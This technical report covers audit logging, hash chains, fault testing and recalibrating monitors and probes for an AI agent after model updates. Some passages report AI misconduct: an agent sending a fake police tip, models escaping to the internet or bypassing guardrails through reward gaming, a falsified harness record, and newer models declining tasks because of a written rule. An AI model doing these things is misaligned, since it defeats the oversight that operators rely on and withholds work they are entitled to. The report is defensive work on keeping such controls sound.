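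Some harmful actions, such as the police tip, still fall under no rule. A daily list of everything the agent sent to outsiders, sorted by the kind of recipient, could help staff notice that it had written to a police department as well as to hotels. For larger volumes, a classifier that needs little compute can select runs for a more careful model or a person to review, as in the two-stage systems described earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that Anthropic used such a sweep to look for models that had reached the open internet during tests. The travel company would need more than two and a half years to produce that many runs. Anthropic's sweep came after the incidents, but a smaller one every night would find problems while the travel company could still recall a payment or warn a hotel.

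The team that runs the agent understands the log entries best, but it has a reason to judge its own system leniently. The head of customer service owns the refund rule and should get the cases where the rule's wording is unclear. Someone outside both teams should be able to read the log without asking them for an extract. Whoever finds a serious problem needs the authority to use the stop switch. The company should restrict access to conversations and log that access too.

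After its security incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's investigators get transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and may interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. The initial term is eight weeks, and both sides can extend it. The transcripts from the surrounding period are particularly valuable because a company that chooses which transcripts to share can unintentionally leave out revealing ones. Governments are becoming readers as well. Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved US agencies, and *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House now requires disclosure.

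The travel company can measure how long its reviewers take to report a violation. Zhao proposes testing an audit method by planting known violations, deleting fields or whole records, and counting how often the auditors reach the right verdict, but has not yet run that test. A simpler version would be enough to start. Once a month, an engineer pays a 350-euro refund to one of the company's own cards without a supervisor's approval, tells only the head of audit, and notes how many days pass before a reviewer reports it.

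## Keeping the log complete when parts of the system fail

A reviewer can find the planted refund only if the log still has an entry for it. Entries can disappear when a database crashes, a disk fills up or two servers write at the same moment. The usual protections against tampering don't reveal these losses, because they establish that nobody has altered the entries in the log (integrity). Separate measures are needed to ensure that every relevant event has an entry (completeness).

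### What a hash chain reveals

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the data gives a different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the one before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula for a system that logs decisions about agents' tool calls:

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i in a fixed format, hᵢ is its fingerprint, SHA-256 is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, h₀. For the travel company's 420-euro refund, with invented four-character fingerprints, the chain could look like this:

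| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a refund of 420 euros on booking K17 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Supervisor S-14 approves it | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Payment service pays 420 euros | b290 | 4fd8 |

If someone changes the amount in entry 1 to 240 euros, the entry's recomputed fingerprint no longer matches the value stored in entry 2. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 refers to its fingerprint, b290. But if someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still match, so the log passes verification with no trace of the payment.

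### Signatures, checkpoints and outside fingerprints

A chain alone is also weak against anyone who can rewrite the whole log, since recomputing every fingerprint takes little time. Digital signatures make this harder. The logging service signs with a private key and an auditor checks the signature with the matching public key, so only someone with the private key can produce a valid replacement. In *Janus*, a logging system for agents that make payments, Arslan (2026) points out that signatures prove who wrote a log but not that it is the only log that writer produced.

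Signing every entry separately is slow, so many systems sign batches. They build a Merkle tree, which combines fingerprints in pairs until one is left, called the root. For four entries with fingerprints a, b, c and d, and H as the hash function, the root is:

H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

A signed root is a checkpoint for the whole batch. To prove that the third entry belongs to the batch, the company supplies that entry, the fingerprint d and the combined fingerprint H(a ‖ b). The auditor can then recompute the root without seeing the other three customers' records. For a batch of 1,024 entries, the proof needs only ten fingerprints in addition to the entry itself.

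*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also links the batches. Each published fingerprint combines the new batch's root with the previous published fingerprint, so a missing batch leaves a gap. It then places these fingerprints with an outside party, which is called anchoring. If the travel company anchors the fingerprint of entry 3 and the entry later disappears, the shortened log no longer matches the anchored fingerprint.

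Bindschaedler and colleagues compared five ways of anchoring. They think storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits. Business partners who agree on an auditor in advance can use a timestamping service or a public log. A public blockchain is justified mainly when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. Anchoring once every 100 events on a low-cost blockchain came to $2.30 per 100,000 events. At 500,000 events a day, the travel company would pay $11.50 a day, but a timestamping service would probably be enough for disputes about refunds.

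Anchoring leaves two gaps. First, an operator can suppress records before the next checkpoint, as Racioppi (2026) concedes about *Mandato*, a design that seals its checkpoints with outside timestamps. In Shaw's system, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet. Second, anchoring cannot reveal an event that never entered the log. Zhao proves this with the same kind of argument as for the logged confirmation, by showing that leaving an action out changes none of the entries, signatures or checkpoints that an auditor can check. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

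### Shaw's rule and the 70 runs

Shaw tested a way to prevent such losses when equipment fails. The system, a policy decision point called Oathpost, checks the rules and approvals, adds the record to the customer's hash chain in a database, and returns a verdict only after the database confirms that the record is on disk. If any step fails, it returns an error instead, and the software calling the tool applies the fail mode for that agent. In fail-open mode, that software first writes a "gap marker" to its own disk to record that the call ran without a decision.

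The experiment used 13 kinds of fault:

- the database stopped, crashed or froze (three faults)
- the network connection to it broke and later recovered, or broke and was reset (two)
- the database answered with a short or a long delay (two)
- the storage for the records filled up (one)
- the decision point itself crashed (one)
- the rule engine crashed or froze (two)
- the cache that holds counters and budgets crashed or froze (two).

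Shaw tested each fault in five runs and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70. Each run lasted 75 seconds at 30 requests a second. The test program gave every request a unique number and kept its own list of the answers, which a checker then compared with the chain.

Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received an error and 1,668 received no answer. Each decision that reached the test program had exactly one entry in its chain, and every recorded decision matched a request the program had sent. Every chain passed verification. As the storage filled up, for example, Oathpost used the remaining space and then refused every request until Shaw freed some.

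Because a checker that never finds a loss might be unable to detect one, Shaw ran five more tests with a database setting that confirms an entry before it is on disk, and crashed the database in each. Seven decisions that the test program had already received were missing afterwards, at least one in every run. All five chains still passed verification because the lost entries were the newest.

The control makes the clean results much more convincing. But records are likely to be lost only in the fraction of a second around a crash, so the number of crashes matters more than the number of requests. At 95 per cent confidence, five clean runs can't rule out a fault that loses a record in up to 45 per cent of crashes. The results are also limited because Shaw wrote both Oathpost and the checker, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test power cuts.

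### Why a recorded decision may not have been carried out

Shaw's rule ensures that every answered decision has a record, but the log can still contain decisions that were never acted on. The decision point can store "allow" and crash before the answer reaches the harness. This happened to some of the 287 requests that got no answer but still had a record. One more request had a record but received an error. Another 4,548 decisions, 3.6 per cent of the total, arrived after the two-second deadline in Oathpost's client software, which would by then have applied the fail mode. For a fail-closed refund, the log would contain an approval for a payment that was never made.

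This problem remains whatever the order of the steps, because a system can't store a record and deliver an answer over a network in a single indivisible operation. Shaw suggests sending the deadline with the request, so that the decision point can refuse the request once the deadline has passed. That would reduce the number of such records but not eliminate them.

Shaw also tested whether the client software obeyed the fail modes when the database, the decision point or the cache crashed. In 17,810 calls, no fail-closed call ran without a recorded approval. When the cache crashed, 65 fail-open calls had both a decision and a gap marker, because the client stopped waiting and the decision point finished anyway. An auditor who counted the two kinds of record separately would count those calls twice. Oathpost's default is fail-open, so the result for fail-closed calls applies only if the operator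 changes that setting.

The confirmation can also get lost after the action. If the payment service pays 420 euros and its confirmation never arrives, a retry might pay the customer twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected faults of this kind and checked the results against a separate record in the target system. In 200 pairs of crashes and repeated requests, simpler designs repeated the action 117 times. The full design never did, because each action had a fixed number that the target used to recognise repeats.

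However, preventing duplicates does not establish whether an action was completed. When Xu turned off the step that queries the target after a crash, all 100 crashes that followed a completed action remained ambiguous. The travel company should therefore log the result of each payment as a separate entry, and its software should query the payment service whenever an approved refund has no result. Logging these results requires working storage. When Xu prevented the software from writing evidence, 75 of 100 trials remained unresolved because the software would not mark an action as complete without its record.

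### The cost of waiting for the disk

With one customer's agents on one chain, Oathpost handled at most a median of 58.5 decisions a second while answering 99 per cent of them within half a second. The travel company's 500,000 daily requests average 5.8 a second, so it would reach that limit at about ten times its normal load if each request needed one decision, or five times if each needed two tool calls, as the refund did. The margin could be smaller, since the limit ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 decisions a second over five repetitions.

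Each new log entry needs the fingerprint of the one before, so Oathpost locks the end of the chain while it adds an entry. It holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds. Waiting for the disk takes about 2.5 milliseconds of that, and communicating with the database and preparing the entry take most of the rest. Shaw estimates that a database three milliseconds further away would roughly halve the maximum rate at which Oathpost can add entries.

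Separate chains avoid the queue. Four customers with their own chains and decision points completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one customer did. The travel company could keep a chain for each region and combine the latest fingerprint from each in a regular checkpoint, but this would make verification more complicated.

The lock is necessary because programs that add entries to the same log file at the same time can lose records. In an experiment without a lock in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), 9.66 per cent of the records disappeared with two writers, 21.93 per cent with four and 31.32 per cent with eight. No component had crashed, and the same log had been complete when the actions ran one after another. A lock, together with a single write that waits for the disk, prevented any loss in every repetition, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.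 The travel company's ten payment servers could easily cause this problem if they shared a simple log file.

Jing also found that the program that read the log silently skipped damaged lines, so nobody would learn of them without a separate count. The nightly program that recomputes verdicts should report every line it can't read.

### Faster designs that store records later

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) measures how much faster a system runs when it doesn't wait for the disk. On one machine, a prototype handled 27,193 requests a second with a median delay of 0.14 milliseconds when it left the disk write to the operating system. When it waited for the disk after each record, it handled about 242 a second with a delay of 16 milliseconds. Each answer comes with a signed receipt showing whether the record is on disk, so a payment service could refuse to act if it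 isn't.

Other systems answer first and send their records in batches. According to Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, the rule engine uploads its records periodically and retries if an upload fails. Shaw adds that it holds them in memory and drops the oldest when space runs out. The Open Agent Passport, although fail-closed, also writes its audit record only after answering. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes PayPal's shared gateway for language models. According to Shaw, the gateway's first queue for audit records lost data in production without warning.

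Arslan's Janus is faster because it collects records from several simultaneous requests and saves them with one disk write, a technique called group commit. It still answers each request only after saving that request's record.

| Design | When it answers | Reported speed | What a failure can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw's Oathpost | After saving each record | 58.5 decisions a second per chain | No answered decision in 70 runs |
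| Arslan's Janus | After a shared disk write | 5.4 ms added for one request at a time, 13.5 ms for eight | One confirmed record in 40 when a backup server took over |
| Beshane's prototype without waiting | Before the record is safely on disk | 27,193 requests a second | The most recent records |
| Open Policy Agent's decision logs | Before the upload | No comparable figure | Records still in memory |

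The speeds come from different machines and cover different amounts of work, so they can't be used to rank the products. Arslan also warns that the virtual disk in the Janus speed tests may have confirmed writes it had not completed. In a separate test on a real disk, Janus crashed and restarted 81,033 times without damage to the log. The loss occurred when the main server crashed and a backup with a copy of the log took over. The backup's copy still passed verification, though it had presumably fallen slightly behind. A company that relies on a backup server should therefore wait until the backup has the record too.

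The travel company can choose a method for each tool. Refunds, cancellations and emails should wait until their log records are on disk, because the company may have to explain their effects. Reading a booking can use the faster method, but reading a passport should wait, because the rule on later emails depends on its log record.

### Reconciling with a record the agent doesn't write

A log can be missing events even when the database works perfectly, because the harness may never send them. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports this fault in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. If the model sends several tool calls in one reply, the harness refuses them and asks for one, but records neither the reply nor the refusal. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason, and nothing in those records indicated a gap.

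The researchers also added a hash chain to another coding agent's harness and made the harness falsify its own record in 28 runs. The chain passed verification every time, but a separate log of the traffic between the harness and the model exposed every falsification.

Careful reading is a less reliable way to detect altered records than comparing them with a second log. When Dai and colleagues made one alteration to each of 115 records, one of the best AI readers flagged 49 per cent of the altered copies and 5 per cent of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 per cent of the altered copies and 10 per cent of the originals. In a later test, a program compared each record with the outside log and looked for entries missing from either one. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. This method can miss changes to data that never pass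 through the outside log, such as the last tool result of a run.

For refunds, the payment provider's statement is a better second record than anything the travel company runs itself. The company can match the two by a reference number that it sends with each payment:

| Company's log | Provider's statement | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and result | Payment | Check that the amounts agree |
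| Approval, no result | Payment | Add the missing result as a new entry |
| Approval, no result | No payment | Find out whether the customer is still waiting |
| Result | No payment | Find out whether the payment failed or the entry is false |
| Refusal | Payment | Stop the tool, because enforcement has failed |
| Nothing | Payment | Look for a lost record or a route around the check |

### Testing for lost records

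Before launch and after any change to the logging software, the company should run the following test in a copy of the system that can't move real money.

1. **Keep an independent list.** A test program sends refund requests with unique numbers and saves every answer on another machine. The requests should include some that the rules forbid, because Shaw's runs included no enforced refusals.
2. **Inject one fault at a time.** Engineers crash and freeze the database, cut its network connection, fill its disk and crash the decision point while requests are arriving. They also run all ten payment servers at once and, if possible, cut the power. Sixty crashes without a loss would put the loss rate per crash below about 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.
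3. **Reconcile in both directions.** After each fault, a program compares the log with the list of answers and with the test payment service's own records. Every answered decision needs exactly one entry, and every payment needs an approval. The program counts approvals without payments separately, because Shaw's design permits them.
4. **Cause a loss on purpose.** An engineer crashes the database with the setting that confirms records too early. In other runs, the engineer deletes the newest entry, duplicates an entry, adds a decision that nobody requested, and removes an entry from the middle before recomputing and re-signing the chain. The comparison has to report every one of these changes. If it misses any, the company has to repair the comparison and repeat the earlier runs, because their clean results could have hidden the same kind of loss.

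## Finding which controls a model update disturbs

Suppose the provider of the travel company's model replaces it with a new release in January. The company has changed none of its rules, thresholds or log fields, but some of its controls may now work differently. Whether a control is affected depends mainly on what it takes as input, so the company can predict a likely fault for each kind of control and test for that first.

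| Input | Example | What a new model probably changes | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and stored records | Refund limit in the payment service | Which calls arrive and by what route, but not the verdict on a given call | Correct blocks, false blocks and payments that bypassed the check |
| Text | Classifier for dangerous advice | The wording and length of answers, but not the score of a given answer | Errors on the new model's own answers |
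| The model's obedience to instructions | "Never promise a refund date" in the prompt | How often the model complies | What the model does when a customer insists |
| Internal activations | Probe for harmful requests | The score of the very same prompt | False alarms at the current threshold |
| Past behaviour | Alarm for unusual runs | What counts as normal | Decisions of the old and new models on the same requests |

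Some controls combine a model's output with fixed values. The refund rule that escalates a case when a classifier's score reaches 0.5 also contains a fixed price limit. The limit should still work after the update, but the company has to test the score again.

### Tool calls and instructions

A gate treats a given call the same way whichever model made it, but the effect of instructions in a prompt depends on the model. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 200 real security incidents from the financial sector. Two language models drafted response plans from a list of five actions, some of which, such as cutting a computer off from the network, needed approval. Adding the policy to the prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6 break the rules far more often and GPT-5.2 slightly less often. A fixed program then checked the plans and removed 466 unapproved actions,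 without reducing how many of the human analysts' own steps the plans covered.

By design, the program's verdicts do not depend on the model, so the result for the prompt is more informative. The models could only propose plans, not act on them, so the experiment could not show whether a model would reach a forbidden result in another way.

In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), Kang, Hsu and colleagues tested instructions alone. They gave three open-weight models the same role description, rules and invented memories of past decisions, then put them through 96 workplace scenarios. In each scenario the model chose an action, and a follow-up message challenged its choice. Over 5,760 runs, including repeats and variations, they compared how often each model still followed the rules. With the full set of instructions, Gemma 4 did so in 97.1 per cent of runs,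 DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 94.5 per cent and GLM-5.3-Flash in 93.8 per cent. Replacing Gemma with GLM would have roughly doubled violations, from 2.9 to 6.2 per cent. Replacing GLM with DeepSeek would have made no detectable difference.

Before each scenario, the researchers also asked the model how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, so asking a new model whether it will comply is useless as a test. The role description and memories raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two models. An added instruction that the model's values had survived an update also made no clear difference.

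These differences are fairly small. The one between Gemma and DeepSeek has a confidence interval from 0.1 to 5.3 points, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The models also came from different makers, and successive releases from one maker may differ less.

A new model can disturb a gate by formatting its output differently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial that gave several Claude versions the same prompts. Opus 4.5 wrapped its outputs in extra data, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and Haiku 3.5 added explanations to output that should have been only code. One database function passed every test with Sonnet 4 and failed one the next day, which could be due to an unannounced change or ordinary variation between runs. If the travel company's new model writes "420 euros" where the gate requires the number 420,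 a fail-closed gate will refuse legitimate refunds and a fail-open gate will let refunds through unchecked.

Improving the model can make a gate less worthwhile. Suppose a gate makes 40 correct blocks and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 80 per cent. If the new model attempts a tenth as many violations and the number of false blocks stays the same, precision falls to 4 correct blocks in 14, or 29 per cent. That is below the 32 per cent the company needs if each false block loses a customer worth 200 euros.

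### Controls on text

A new model directly affects a classifier that checks the answers, because it will word them differently, but not one that receives only the customer's message. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes training a guard model on example answers from a small language model, then training it again on answers from a stronger one. The second version did better on specialist questions about finance, medicine and law, but slightly worse on public tests. A guard model's accuracy therefore depends partly on which model's answers it learned from. This is only indirect evidence that a model update affects a guard, because the experiment did not test an existing guard on a new model's answers.

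The travel company has to run that test itself. It should send its stored customer messages to the new model and have reviewers label a sample of the answers. Reusing the old model's answers would only reproduce the old scores.

The judge may change as well. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measures how an AI evaluator influences an agent that adapts to its feedback. The researchers ran the same protocol in May and June 2026 with the same dated version of GPT-4o as evaluator. The measured influence averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May and was zero in all eight runs in June, which they attribute to a silent update. A fault in the software that read the answers might also produce exact zeros, but either way the result changed while the model's name stayed the same. The travel company should therefore send its judge a fixed set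 of labelled messages every week, without waiting for a provider to announce a change.

### Probes after compression and fine-tuning

Activation probes, which score the numbers a model computes internally, are the controls that depend most directly on the model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models with about 2 and 7 billion parameters. Some probes detected harmful requests, private data or high-stakes situations, and others separated dangerous requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Duan then compressed or fine-tuned the models and tested the unchanged probes again. Each of the 2,520 tests used a different combination of model, probe task, update, depth in the network and training sample.

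The main measure was AUC, also called AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Duan counted a drop of at least 0.05 as large.

- **Compression**, which stores the model's parameters less precisely, caused large drops in 0.8 to 3.3 per cent of tests, depending on the method. No probe fell below an AUC of 0.70, Duan's limit for a usable probe.
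- **Fine-tuning** caused large drops in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, and 13.75 per cent of probes ended below 0.70.

Results also varied with the probe's task. Probes for private data had large drops in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separated dangerous requests from harmless lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning had specifically changed how the models handled private data, which may explain part of the difference.

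Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, and these probes recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost AUC. The models had therefore kept the information, but in a form that the old probes no longer read correctly. This suggests a repair that needs no new labels. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitted a mathematical map that converts the new model's internal numbers into approximations of the old model's. The old probe then scores the converted numbers.

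Of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe passed if it recovered half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. Typical results were much better, with probes for harmful requests returning to an AUC of 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the update. The map needs numbers from both the old and updated models, so the company must run the prompts through the old model before losing access to it.

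Duan also trained a program to predict which probes would degrade most. A company could use it to decide which probes to test first, but would still need to test them. The percentages come from only two fairly small models, so they may not hold for larger ones or for a provider's full releases.

### How a good ranking can hide a bad threshold

A probe can keep its AUC and still become unusable, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose four harmless requests score 1, 2, 3 and 4, two harmful ones score 6 and 7, and the software flags anything that scores 5 or more. It flags only the harmful requests. An update then adds 2 to every score, so the harmless requests score 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the harmful ones 8 and 9. Every harmful request still scores higher than every harmless one, so AUC is still 1, but the software now flags half of the harmless requests.

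Shire and Kim measured this effect on 16 updates of public models, two of them with a second dataset, which gave 18 cases. They set each threshold to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts and left the probe and threshold unchanged after the update. In the worst case, false alarms rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent while AUROC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. For the travel company, false alarms would rise from about 5,000 to 75,600 a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them would take 3,780 hours a day instead of 250.

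The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 cases, and in those cases the probe also caught more harmful prompts. In the worst case, detection rose from 39.6 to 79.1 per cent.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. When Mistral-7B-Instruct went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the false alarm rate fell to about a twentieth of what it had been, but detection also fell, from 73.8 to 36.5 per cent. At those rates, the travel company would catch 18 of its 50 daily violations instead of 37. Its staff would notice only that false alarms had dropped from 5,000 to about 275 a day, and could easily mistake that for an improvement. A check using Duan's AUC criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 cases.

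Real updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. Across the layers of the first group of models, the false-alarm rate changed noticeably in 120 cases. Estimates based only on the shift in the average score came within a factor of 1.5 of the new rate in 32 of those cases. Estimates that also included the change in spread did so in 103.

In the first group, eight of nine false-alarm rates at least doubled. Most of the updates in this group replaced a raw "base" model with a version trained to follow instructions, a larger change than customers will usually see when a provider replaces one release with the next. In the second group, where most updates started from instruction-following models, two of nine rates at least doubled and one fell by more than half. The groups also differed in their data and in how the researchers presented the prompts, so the type of update may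 not explain the gap. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

An update's purpose doesn't show whether it will disturb a probe. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on safety data and, separately, on general instructions. After 25 training steps on one safety dataset, the false-alarm rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general training. Each figure comes from a single training run, but an update that a provider describes as a safety improvement should get the same tests as any other.

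Duan found large drops in AUC, which measures how well a probe ranks examples, in nearly half of the fine-tuning tests. Shire and Kim found much smaller drops in their own fine-tuned models. The two studies used different models, data and training, and neither explains why the results differ. A company with a probe should measure both AUC and the false-alarm rate.

### Resetting the threshold

Resetting a threshold takes four steps and needs no new labels:

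1. **Store harmless prompts in advance.** The company keeps at least 1,000 that resemble its current traffic, and limits who can edit them.
2. **Score them through the new model.** With a target of 1 per cent, about 10 of the 1,000 should reach the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's worst case, about 151 would.
3. **Choose a new threshold.** If the count has moved, a program sorts the new scores and picks the lowest threshold that at most 10 prompts reach.
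4. **Measure detection again.** The company scores the harmful prompts it already holds and counts how many reach the new threshold.

In the nine cases of the first group, Shire and Kim's reset brought the average false-alarm rate back to within 2 per cent of its target, but it did not always restore detection. In the worst case, the probe caught 35.1 per cent of harmful prompts after the reset, compared with 39.6 per cent before the update. The company's workload would return to its old level, but with slightly less protection, so the company might prefer to accept some extra false alarms in order to catch more harmful prompts.

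One thousand prompts are too few to set the new threshold precisely, because it depends on roughly the ten highest scores. By chance alone, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 0.5 to 1.7 per cent, or 2,400 to 8,500 false alarms a day at the travel company. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7 to 1.3 per cent.

The prompts also have to include difficult cases. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe's false-alarm rate rose by 17 per cent on a general set of harmless prompts but more than doubled on safe prompts that sound dangerous. The travel company should therefore keep a separate set of harmless questions about diving, medicines and similar subjects.

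The threshold may still need resetting after Duan's repair. Shire and Kim tried the repair with two kinds of map on 27 cases, including their own fine-tuned models. The false-alarm rate was still off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one kind of map, and in 13 with the other. A company that uses the repair should count false alarms afterwards and reset the threshold if the rate is off target.

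If the travel company has no probe, it can use the same four steps for a text classifier that checks answers. It would store harmless customer messages, have the new model answer them, remove any answers that reviewers consider dangerous, and score the rest.

### Baselines that no longer apply

Some controls raise an alarm when an agent departs from its own past behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose one for banks. During validation, software collects at least 500 samples of a high-risk agent's written reasoning, converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages them. They call this average the "Golden Path". In operation, the software compares it with the average of the latest 100 samples:

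drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two averages

A drift of 0 means both averages point in the same direction. If drift passes a threshold, a person reviews some of the samples. If it passes one and a half times the threshold, the agent goes offline.

A new model may produce different wording for the same reasoning, which would make the old average meaningless. The monitor might then raise alarms without cause or, worse, give the bank false confidence. Narayanan and Nagaraj therefore require the bank to suspend the agent, discard the baseline and the recent samples, build a new baseline and threshold, and reinstate the agent only after it passes validation again. They allow no exceptions for agents in the two highest risk classes.

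The threshold needs as much care here as it does for a probe. One common method sets it by splitting the 500 validation samples in half and measuring how much the two averages differ by chance. This makes the threshold too strict, because the live comparison uses a group of 100, whose average varies more than an average of 250. In the paper's simulation, this threshold flagged about 90 per cent of normal high-risk agents. Drawing random groups of 500 and 100, as in the live comparison, solved the problem.

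The simulation used artificial numbers for 17 invented agents, so it confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about real models. The design also relies on written reasoning, which Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge does not always reflect how a model reached its decision. The travel company could instead use tool calls for its baseline, such as the average number of records the agent reads before a refund. The design detects new versions by asking the provider, so it would miss an unannounced change like the one suspected in GPT-4o.

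*RADE* (2026) provides a simpler measure that can compare two models directly. It is the share of stored requests for which the old and new versions choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, escalating or authorising an action. If the type changes for 60 of 2,000 requests, the figure is 3 per cent, and staff can read all 60. A change may be an improvement, so the figure is grounds for reviewing the update rather than rejecting it. The measure also misses changes within a type. A refund of 42 euros instead of 420 counts as the same type of outcome, so the company has to compare the amounts too.

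The results for some requests will change by chance. Kang, Hsu and colleagues dealt with this by running each model twice under identical conditions and comparing the difference between models with the difference between runs of the same model. If two runs of the travel company's old model give different results on 40 of the 2,000 requests, 60 changes between the old and new models are much less alarming.

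A record of good conduct is also a baseline. If the company let the agent cancel bookings without approval because of 300 clean cases, those cases are evidence about the old model. The company should require approval again until the new model has its own record.

### Do better models need fewer rules?

Companies add rules after failures but seldom remove them. A better model may no longer make the mistakes that prompted them, and many rules then only take up space and cause false blocks. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) examined this problem over six weeks in a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI agent tools edited daily. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had responded to 23 of the 118 recorded failures with a written rule for the agents and to 38 with code, such as a check that rejects a faulty edit. For the other 57, the only response was to correct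 the affected document. The rules grew from about 4,900 to 15,100 words, despite a clean-up midway that removed almost a third of the text.

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi tested which fixes still mattered by recreating the situation before each of five failures and giving Claude Sonnet 5.5 the original task three times with the fix and three times without it.

| Past failure | Type of fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
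|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using forbidden punctuation in a letter | Code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Running a command that erased unsaved notes | Code | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

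Three of the four failures that could be tested did not return, which supports the view that some rules are no longer needed. But only the reversed-decision test removed a written rule and reached the situation the rule was written for. The punctuation test left a written ban in place in both conditions, and no run came close to the destructive command. Three runs without a failure are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 per cent.

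The outdated counts returned every time because they come from one file changing while another keeps the old number, not from a tendency of the model. The travel company would have the same problem if a prompt still gave the approval threshold as 500 euros after the control plane had lowered it to 300. A better model would still lack the new figure, but a program can compare the threshold in the prompt with the one in the control plane.

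The effects of written rules also varied unpredictably across models. The rule about time estimates made no difference to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs with the rule and two of three without it. Another rule required agents to postpone inessential work when a deadline was near. Sonnet 4.5 did the estimation task anyway, while Sonnet 5 and 5.5 declined it in every run. A model update can therefore cause a rule that the previous model ignored to start blocking work.

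The opposing view is that more capable models will find routes that nobody wrote a rule for. In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. As models improve, they also get better at gaming training rewards, which can include bypassing guardrails if that earns a higher score. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

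The report is hard to dismiss because it has so many sources with knowledge of the internal debates. But they are anonymous, and the article doesn't specify which guardrails the models bypassed or how. Bypassing an instruction would be much less surprising than bypassing a payment service that holds the only working credential. The models are also stronger than any the travel company can rent today, though it may be able to rent similar ones within a year.

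Gaps in rules can also matter with ordinary models. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's guard against the command that erases notes matched only one exact form of it, so it missed the same command with an extra option in the middle. In the airline experiment, even GPT-5.2 attempted forbidden changes.

Both views can be right, because they concern different rules. Better models will probably make fewer careless mistakes, so reminders in the prompt will become less useful. A refund limit will still be useful, because it also protects the company when a model is deceived or pursues the wrong goal. Keeping the limit does little harm if it rarely blocks a legitimate refund.

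The travel company can therefore treat written rules and limits in code differently after an update. For each written rule, it should record the failure and the model version that led to it, then replay the failure with the rule removed. This is cheap, as Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. If a few hundred varied replays produce no failure, the company can drop the rule. It should keep a limit in code unless the action it restricts is no longer possible or another check covers every way of taking that action.

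If a gate stops blocking anything after an update, the company may still need it, because the new model could be issuing forbidden refunds in a way the gate doesn't check. Before removing the gate, the company should look for such refunds in the payment provider's statement.

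## Admitting a new model without losing the controls

The travel company has to fit its tests between the day its provider announces a model's retirement and the day the model is shut down. It needs a fixed order of steps and a plan for when it gets no notice.

### How much time a provider gives

Anthropic launched an average of one model a month over the past year. Its *Release notes* list 11 generally available models launched between 5 February and 7 October 2026, and Releasebot's *Claude Developer Platform Updates & Release Notes* adds a twelfth, Claude Fable 5.2, on 9 November. The Opus line had five releases, on average 57 days apart.

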